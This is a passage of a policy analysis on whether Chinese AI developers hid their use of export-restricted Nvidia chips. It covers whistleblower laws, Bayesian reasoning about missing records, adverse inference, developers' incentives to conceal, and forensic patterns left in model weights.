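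A duty to report does not guarantee complete information, as the Commission has found in a different area. OpenAI and Anthropic must report serious incidents involving their models, and both did so, but Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. It therefore sent both companies more questions in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

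The maximum fine for a violation is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. That is roughly a tenth of the value of the hardware that V4-Pro's training would have required, according to the Unemployment Labs estimate.

### Protection and rewards for informants

An employee who saw the machines or was told to delete a log could supply facts that no document records. The main proposal to encourage whistleblowers is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a reward programme at BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026. In June it was pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

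Under the Senate's text in the Congressional Record (2026), an informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the amount collected. Informants need not be US citizens and could report anonymously through a lawyer, although BIS could require their names before paying. People personally named on the Entity List or certain sanctions lists would not qualify. Compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the people most likely to know about a violation, would not qualify in most cases, but they could if they had reported the matter internally at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation.

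BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) incorrectly gives this interval as 30 days. An employee dismissed for reporting could sue in a US court for reinstatement and double back pay.

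These provisions would help an engineer at a Chinese developer much less than they appear to. A US court cannot effectively order a company in Hangzhou to rehire someone, and an informant there might face prosecution under Chinese law. The reward also depends on what the government collects. An informant would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine paid by an American server builder, but nothing if a Chinese developer never paid the same fine. The bill is therefore more likely to attract informants who work for sellers, carriers and foreign data centres.

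The bill is modelled on the reward programme of the US securities regulator, the SEC. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits that programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. The SEC programme is already in force, but it concerns securities fraud, so a tip about chips would qualify only if the case involved such fraud, for example if a listed company had deceived its investors about its exports. The US Treasury has a similar programme for tips about money laundering and breaches of sanctions, which likewise covers smuggled chips only if the case involves one of those offences.

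Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it offers no rewards. It mainly helps people who work in Europe, so it would protect few of those who know what happened in a Chinese data centre. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain to the European Commission if they think the developer has neglected its documentation duties. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for these complaints.

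### How much a gap changes the odds

Investigators will often have neither the record nor a witness and will have to decide what the gap itself shows. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. If C means that the developer is concealing a restricted chip and M means that a certain record is missing, then

P(C | M) ÷ P(not C | M) = [P(C) ÷ P(not C)] × [P(M | C) ÷ P(M | not C)].

The left side is the odds of concealment after the investigator notices that the record is missing. These equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the record is missing when a developer conceals a chip, divided by how often it is missing when a developer doesn't.

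In an example with invented numbers, an investigator begins with even odds of concealment, 1 to 1. The record is missing in 90 per cent of cases of concealment and in 30 per cent of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the missing record raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how common innocent absence is. In the following table, also with invented numbers, the record is always missing in 90 per cent of cases of concealment:

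| Innocent cases in which the record is missing | Likelihood ratio | Probability of concealment, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 67% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 85% | 1.06 | 51% | 11% |

An investigator learns almost nothing from a missing record if innocent developers lack it almost as often as dishonest ones. Even if dishonest developers lack it three times as often, concealment that was unlikely to begin with remains unlikely.

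An investigator who counts missing records against a developer also has to count in its favour a record that names no restricted chip. In the example, 10 per cent of concealing developers and 70 per cent of innocent ones have such a record, so finding one lowers the probability of concealment from 50 to 12.5 per cent.

Several gaps can also have the same cause. A company that has decided not to discuss its hardware will leave the chip out of the model card, the technical report and the code repository, so the second and third omissions add very little evidence. Multiplying even odds by 3 for each omission would give 27 to 1, or 96 per cent, which is too high because it treats the three omissions as independent.

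### A silent model card, unreadable weights and deleted logs

A model card that doesn't name the training hardware is weak evidence of concealment, because the omission is common. Ríos and colleagues found no public sign of the hardware for more than 40 per cent of popular models. If 40 per cent of innocent developers and all developers with something to hide omit it, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises a 50 per cent probability of concealment to 71 per cent. Of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, 62 per cent lack this information, and using that figure instead lowers the ratio to 1.6.

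These rates may not fit DeepSeek well. It named its chips for V3 but not for V4, and that change is somewhat more informative than silence from a company that never names its chips. But DeepSeek drew much political attention between the two releases, which could make even a company whose chips were all lawful more cautious.

Weights without a readable hardware pattern, such as those of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, are even weaker evidence. A developer that didn't know of the pattern couldn't have removed it deliberately to hide the chip, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The absence may count slightly against the use of Blackwell chips, since they often leave a pattern. For models initialised after November 2026, when the method became public, a missing pattern could be more suspicious, especially if it disappears from one developer's models but not from others'.

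Missing logs are stronger evidence of concealment if they disappeared after an order to preserve them. Suppose that a court orders a developer on 1 March to keep all logs from a training run, and that by 10 March the ones listing the machines are gone. A disk may have failed, or nobody may have switched off an automatic deletion, but such losses should be rare after an order. If they happen in 5 per cent of innocent cases and 90 per cent of cases of concealment, they are 18 times as likely when the developer is hiding something, and a 50 per cent probability of concealment rises to about 95 per cent.

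A developer that deliberately deleted its training logs may have wanted to hide something other than the chip, such as training on copyrighted text or on another company's model. Unless only the entries with the chip type are missing, the investigator needs other evidence to connect the deletion with the chip.

### Adverse inference

Courts have a related rule called adverse inference. If a party destroys or withholds evidence that it should have produced, the judge or jury may infer that the evidence would have harmed its case. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies if a party had a duty to preserve a record for actual or expected litigation, the record was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the record cannot be restored or replaced. The court can then instruct the jury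 to presume that the record was unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it, not if the party was merely careless.

The deleted logs could meet all these conditions. The order created the duty, and the timing would be some evidence of intent. But if the data-centre operator had a complete copy, the court would use it instead of guessing at the contents. In a criminal trial, deliberate destruction can be evidence of a guilty mind, but the prosecution must still prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

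Neither a model card that omits the training hardware nor weights that no longer show their starting values clearly support such an inference. No general rule requires a developer to publish what hardware it trained on. Even the documentation under Article 53 goes to authorities, not to the public. A developer also does not have to initialise its models in a way that leaves a pattern, and if training overwrites the starting values, the developer has not destroyed evidence to keep it from a court.

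A request to preserve documents also applies only to the party it is addressed to. In November 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons told the Trump administration to keep all documents about Nvidia's exports of advanced chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. Their letter was not a court order and went to US officials, so DeepSeek would not be defying the senators if it deleted training logs the following week.

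A Chinese developer that refuses to hand over its logs may want to hide its use of a restricted chip, or it may not have the approval that China's Data Security Law requires. US courts can order a company to produce records even if a foreign law forbids it, and can penalise a refusal. But the refusal is weak evidence that the developer used a restricted chip, since a developer with nothing to hide might face the same prohibition.

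Missing proof can also count against a company even when nobody infers that it is hiding something. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, acted against DeepSeek's app because the company had not given her office convincing evidence that it protected German users' data in China, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată din magazinele Apple*. DeepSeek had the burden of proof, so Kamp did not need to show that it had concealed anything. BIS's remote-access rule puts a similar burden on exporters, who are presumed to have known of a forbidden use if a data centre will not identify its customers. That presumption can make an exporter liable, but it is not evidence that a particular developer trained a model there.

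## Whether a developer has reason to conceal

The starting odds in a Bayesian calculation depend partly on what a developer would gain by hiding which chip it used. The argument that it would gain rests on four premises: exposure would harm the developer, concealment makes exposure less likely, concealment takes little money or effort, and a developer caught concealing would face only a small added penalty. The first premise is the hardest to establish, because US authorities have seldom penalized a developer for using restricted chips.

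### The condition for concealing

Let L be the developer's loss if others learn which chip it used, and p₁ the chance that they learn it without concealment. Concealment costs C and lowers the chance to p₂, but if it fails, the developer loses a further E for having concealed. Concealing is then cheaper on average if

p₂(L + E) + C < p₁L.

With the invented numbers L = 100, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and C = 5, not concealing costs 50 on average and concealing costs 35 + 0.3E. The two are equal at E = 50, so the developer gains by concealing only if the added penalty is less than half of the original loss. In general the limit is

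E = [(p₁ − p₂)L − C] ÷ p₂.

| Change to the example | Added penalty at which the developer is indifferent |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Concealment costs 15 instead of 5 | 17 |
| The loss is 50 instead of 100 | 17 |
| Concealment lowers the chance only to 0.4 | 12.5 |
| The loss is 25 instead of 100 | 0 |

If the loss is 25 or less, the developer has no reason to conceal even if nobody would punish it for doing so.

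The same arithmetic can be used to compare silence with more active concealment. Suppose 0.5 is the chance of exposure for a developer that doesn't mention the chip but leaves every trace in place. Naming the chip would make exposure certain and lose the developer the full 100, so silence saves it 50 on average. Removing the traces as well lowers the expected loss from 50 to 41, even with an added penalty of 20. Most of the gain therefore comes from saying nothing, which is also the easiest and safest option.

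### The Entity List

The most obvious risk for a developer caught using restricted chips would be placement on the Entity List. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell it even ordinary equipment and software covered by US export rules. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* points out that even replacement parts for existing data centres can become hard to get.

A developer in China has less to lose from being put on the Entity List than a cloud company in Singapore, because BIS already presumes it will deny licences to export Blackwell chips to China, even if the buyer isn't listed. The main additional loss would be the chance of a licence for H200s. Being listed also doesn't completely cut an organisation off from chips or investors. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought its two H200s after 25 years on the list. BIS listed Zhipu, one of DeepSeek's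 Chinese competitors, in January 2025, and a year later Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong.

For most of 2026, BIS was also unwilling to use the list. A committee of several US departments had approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The administration then held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid friction with Beijing, as also reported in Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). BIS added no one to the list between October 2025 and mid-November 2026, which The Straits Times called the longest such pause in more than a decade. Neither the press report of smuggled Blackwell chips at DeepSeek nor the official's accusation, both made during this pause, led to a listing.

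The inaction was controversial inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and several others had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (CBS News, *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*). Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, called the lack of enforcement "the real scandal" (The Tribune, *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen’s testimony*, 2026).

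The pause ended on 23 November, when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group were not among them. BIS needed only a "significant risk" of diversion to list a company, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* notes that BIS cited no specific violation by Alibaba's unit Apex. BIS thus listed companies without proving a diversion but did not list a developer that a US official had accused, which weakens the argument for concealment because that argument assumes that exposure brings the penalty.

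The practical effect of the November listings is also disputed. McGuire objected that BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that rely on US technology. Since Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, he thought the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply of them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. This is convincing for Blackwell chips, but the omission could still matter for weaker ones.

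Congress has since put pressure on both Nvidia and the Commerce Department. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. The committee had also invited Commerce Secretary Lutnick to a public hearing, but he agreed instead to a private sworn interview on 17 December, as NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath* reports. The committee has already authorised a subpoena to compel him if he doesn't appear, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

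None of this has yet harmed a Chinese developer, but it may make exposure riskier for developers of future models. DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released K3 during the pause, when a developer could reasonably have expected the US government to do little. Senator Warren, a critic of the delays, takes over the committee in January.

### Suppliers, H200 licences and investors

A supplier can cut a customer off without waiting for the government. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list 17 months before BIS acted, according to Qazinform. A developer that rents chips could likewise lose its lease if the chips' owner became nervous, and one that uses smuggled chips could lose its dealer.

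Moonshot's experience suggests that a public accusation alone may not have this effect. If the original loan filing, which Moonshot disputes, was accurate, a leasing company arranged finance for Moonshot's B300 servers two weeks after Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot. Moonshot gave up its Indonesian contract only after the remote-access rule came out, so the rule apparently harmed Moonshot more than the accusation did.

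The H200 licences could be worth more. The consultancy Counterpoint Research relays reports that about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, received permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each after President Trump's meetings with President Xi in May 2026. 75,000 H200s have about the same total processing performance as 33,000 B200s, which is 13 to 16 times the size of the cluster that Unemployment Labs estimates for V4-Pro. A developer hoping for such a licence would have a strong reason not to annoy BIS.

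But Tencent was reportedly among the recipients about five months after the Financial Times reported its use of Blackwell chips in Japan. Exposure of lawful use abroad evidently didn't disqualify it. Whether proof of smuggling would have disqualified the company probably depends on relations between Washington and Beijing at the time.

Investors could also penalise a developer if its use of restricted chips came to light. DeepSeek belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, and AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* reports that Tencent proposed buying up to 20 per cent of DeepSeek while Alibaba held separate talks. Tencent and Alibaba both depend on US licences and may not want a stake in a company that BIS could list. But they know the market for rented chips well, so Blackwell use in itself seems unlikely to surprise them. MiniMax faces more risk from investors because its shares have traded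 publicly in Hong Kong since January 2026. Shareholders could bring claims if it made false statements about its chips, which raises the added penalty for lying but not for silence.

### Expectations in Beijing

Chinese authorities want developers to use domestic chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training after technical problems. *Part 1*, from the newsletter AI Proem, reports talk in Chinese AI circles that DeepSeek later delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run well on Huawei chips. If either account is right, DeepSeek had a reason unrelated to US law to play down Nvidia's part in V4.

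Exposure would probably embarrass a developer in Beijing more than harm it, since the Chinese government has defended its AI companies against American accusations. When US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's alleged copying of American models, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the charge (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, in a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). That dispute did not concern chips, but a developer could reasonably expect similar support in one that did. Pressure to favour domestic chips gives a developer more reason to emphasise Huawei's role than to hide every sign of Nvidia's.

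### How much concealment can prevent

A developer controls only some of the ways others might learn about its chips. Suppose informants, suppliers or intelligence agencies would expose the chip with probability 0.3 whatever the developer did, and its own files would independently expose it with probability 0.29. The total probability of exposure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.5, and cleaning the files lowers it to 0.3, as in the first example. If the probability of exposure by outside sources is 0.6, cleaning the files lowers the total only from about 0.72 to 0.6. The developer is then indifferent between cleaning the files and leaving them as they are at an added penalty of 11 instead of 50.

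The record so far resembles the leakier case. Both accusations against DeepSeek came from unnamed sources before V4 was released, and Kratsios relied on US intelligence when he accused Moonshot, according to Fernholz. Clean weights would not have stopped any of these accusations, but might have made them easier to dismiss, because the public would have had no evidence it could check without trusting a source.

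Sellers' records may have been less likely to expose a buyer. After Nvidia's general counsel testified to two House committees, Representative Brian Mast said that the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, as quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic of Nvidia, but if he is right, a buyer had little reason to fear that Nvidia's checks would reveal where the chips went.

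### The cost and the added penalty

A developer that knows about the pattern in the weights can easily avoid it by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor, because PyTorch's generator for such processors doesn't depend on the number of processing units in an AI chip. This would delay the start of a run of several weeks by hours at most.

Removing the pattern afterwards takes more care. In the earlier example of a hundred million weights, the correlation of 0.005 is 50 standard deviations above chance. To reduce that to 8 standard deviations, the level Unemployment Labs expects from luck alone, by adding random noise, a developer would need noise about six times as large as the weights, which would ruin the model. But a developer knows its own seed, so it can recalculate the starting values and subtract what remains of them. That would change a typical weight by about half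 a per cent, probably too little to matter.

Other forms of concealment are riskier. A developer that alters its logs has to trust every engineer who helps. DeepSeek also owes some of its reputation to its detailed technical reports, and being caught in a false statement about Huawei would damage that reputation.

A developer that only stays silent faces little added penalty, and US authorities can hardly enforce the penalties for false statements and destroyed evidence against people who stay in China. This part of the argument is therefore fairly strong for the developer, but not for an American server builder or a Malaysian landlord whose help it might need. Those companies face greater legal danger, which could make them poor partners in a long deception.

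### What the four developers have said

DeepSeek was unusually open about the chips it used for earlier models, but it named no training chip for V4. It disclosed that it used 2,048 H800s for V3 and, in a 2025 article in *Nature*, 512 H800s for the additional training of R1. It acknowledged in the article's supplement that it also owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. BIS restricted the A100 in October 2022, but High-Flyer had already bought a large number by then.

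Moonshot disclosed that it used H800s for Kimi K2 and K2.5. MiniMax reported in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model had taken three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of about $535,000. Ant Group partly disclosed its chips in a 2025 paper on its Ling models, which labelled five types of chip A to E and gave the speed, memory and hourly price of each, but no names. The labels hid little, because chip D's 989 trillion operations per second and 80 gigabytes of memory match those of the H100 and H800.

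In its main comparison, Unemployment Labs lists disclosed H800s for V3, K2 and K2.5, but no disclosed hardware for any of the six models with a Blackwell pattern. It also lists none for MiniMax-M2.7 or Ling-3.0-flash, which have a Hopper pattern, so MiniMax and Ant Group may have become less open about their hardware before they changed chips. But the developers may have named the hardware somewhere the comparison doesn't cover, such as a Chinese-language announcement.

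None of the four is reported to have replied to the November study. Other companies in the wider affair answered quickly. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and the Malaysian company MSFusion denied that anyone else controlled it. Both faced damaging claims about a specific company or relationship, and Alibaba was already facing a sanction. A developer accused only by an independent researcher may stay silent to avoid drawing more attention to the accusation, so the lack of denials is weak evidence that the study is right.

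### The prediction and DeepSeek's conduct

In February the US official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of American chips and to credit Huawei's chips. DeepSeek did not say which chip it used for training in the material it published with V4 two months later, but nothing else in that material fits the official's prediction.

The accusation may have changed what DeepSeek did. After Reuters published the claim about Huawei that the official expected DeepSeek to make, journalists and officials would have been suspicious of it, and DeepSeek would have gained less by making it. The official could therefore have been right about a plan that DeepSeek later dropped. This possibility makes the prediction harder to refute, but it isn't evidence that the prediction was right.

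### Why the traces survived

If the developers had known about the pattern and had a strong reason to hide it, they would presumably have removed it. Perhaps they didn't know about it, didn't care, or thought the use was lawful.

The simplest explanation is that the developers did not know about the pattern. The method became public only in November 2026, and it relies on a side effect of ordinary software that a developer has no other reason to examine. Their ignorance also explains why four separate companies all left the pattern in place. DeepSeek had two months' warning that outsiders might look for technical signs, and removing this one would have taken very little effort.

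DeepSeek might not have worried about a third public accusation, since the government hadn't penalized it after the first two. But complete indifference doesn't explain why it stopped naming its chips. It may have cared about news coverage but not about forensic evidence, though nothing it has said supports that distinction.

Any developer that rented its chips abroad could plausibly have believed the use was lawful. Before the remote-access rule, many people outside these companies thought such rentals were legal. Tom's Hardware wrote on 14 November that this was its understanding, and mentioned a recent deal between Tencent and the American company Oracle. Fernholz quotes Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher who thought the exception made no sense, as describing the position this way: "if you just go over to Malaysia, you can do whatever you want". Moonshot's withdrawal from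 the Indonesian contract also suggests that the company follows the rules on rented chips, although its supplier may have been unable to deliver under the new rule.

This explanation is weaker if DeepSeek used smuggled servers in China, as The Information reported, because the company could hardly have believed they arrived lawfully.

The best explanation for the surviving traces is probably that the developers did not know about them, which is compatible with either of the other explanations. The traces are therefore little evidence of motive, since a developer that wanted to hide smuggled chips and one that had rented them lawfully would both have left the pattern if they did not know about it. If the pattern now disappears from the new models of all four companies at once, the companies probably do care who can identify their chips, though some may only want to avoid unwelcome attention.

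### Reasons for silence other than guilt

Hardware figures are commercially valuable because a competitor who knows the number of chips, their type and the training time can estimate how much a developer spent and how efficiently it works. Publishing them can also attract a lot of attention. In its V3 paper, DeepSeek multiplied its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and estimated a training cost of about $5.6 million. In January 2025 that estimate contributed to a one-day fall of nearly $600 billion in Nvidia's market value, and American politicians began to ask how DeepSeek had got its chips. A company might leave such figures out of its next paper just to avoid that attention.

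Protecting suppliers is another good reason to conceal, and the listings of November 2026 have made it stronger. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apex buys computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba. Apex is now on the Entity List. If a developer names a GB300 in its technical report, journalists and officials will ask which data centre in the region had enough of them, and there may be only a few candidates. The provider could then lose its supply of chips, even if the lease was lawful when it was signed. Rental contracts may also forbid the customer to identify the provider.

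Because BIS has reinterpreted its 2023 control, even a developer that believed its rental was lawful has reason to be cautious. If it followed the common understanding of the law in 2025, publishing an accurate account of its hardware could now cause trouble for its supplier, and its lawyers might well advise it to say nothing.
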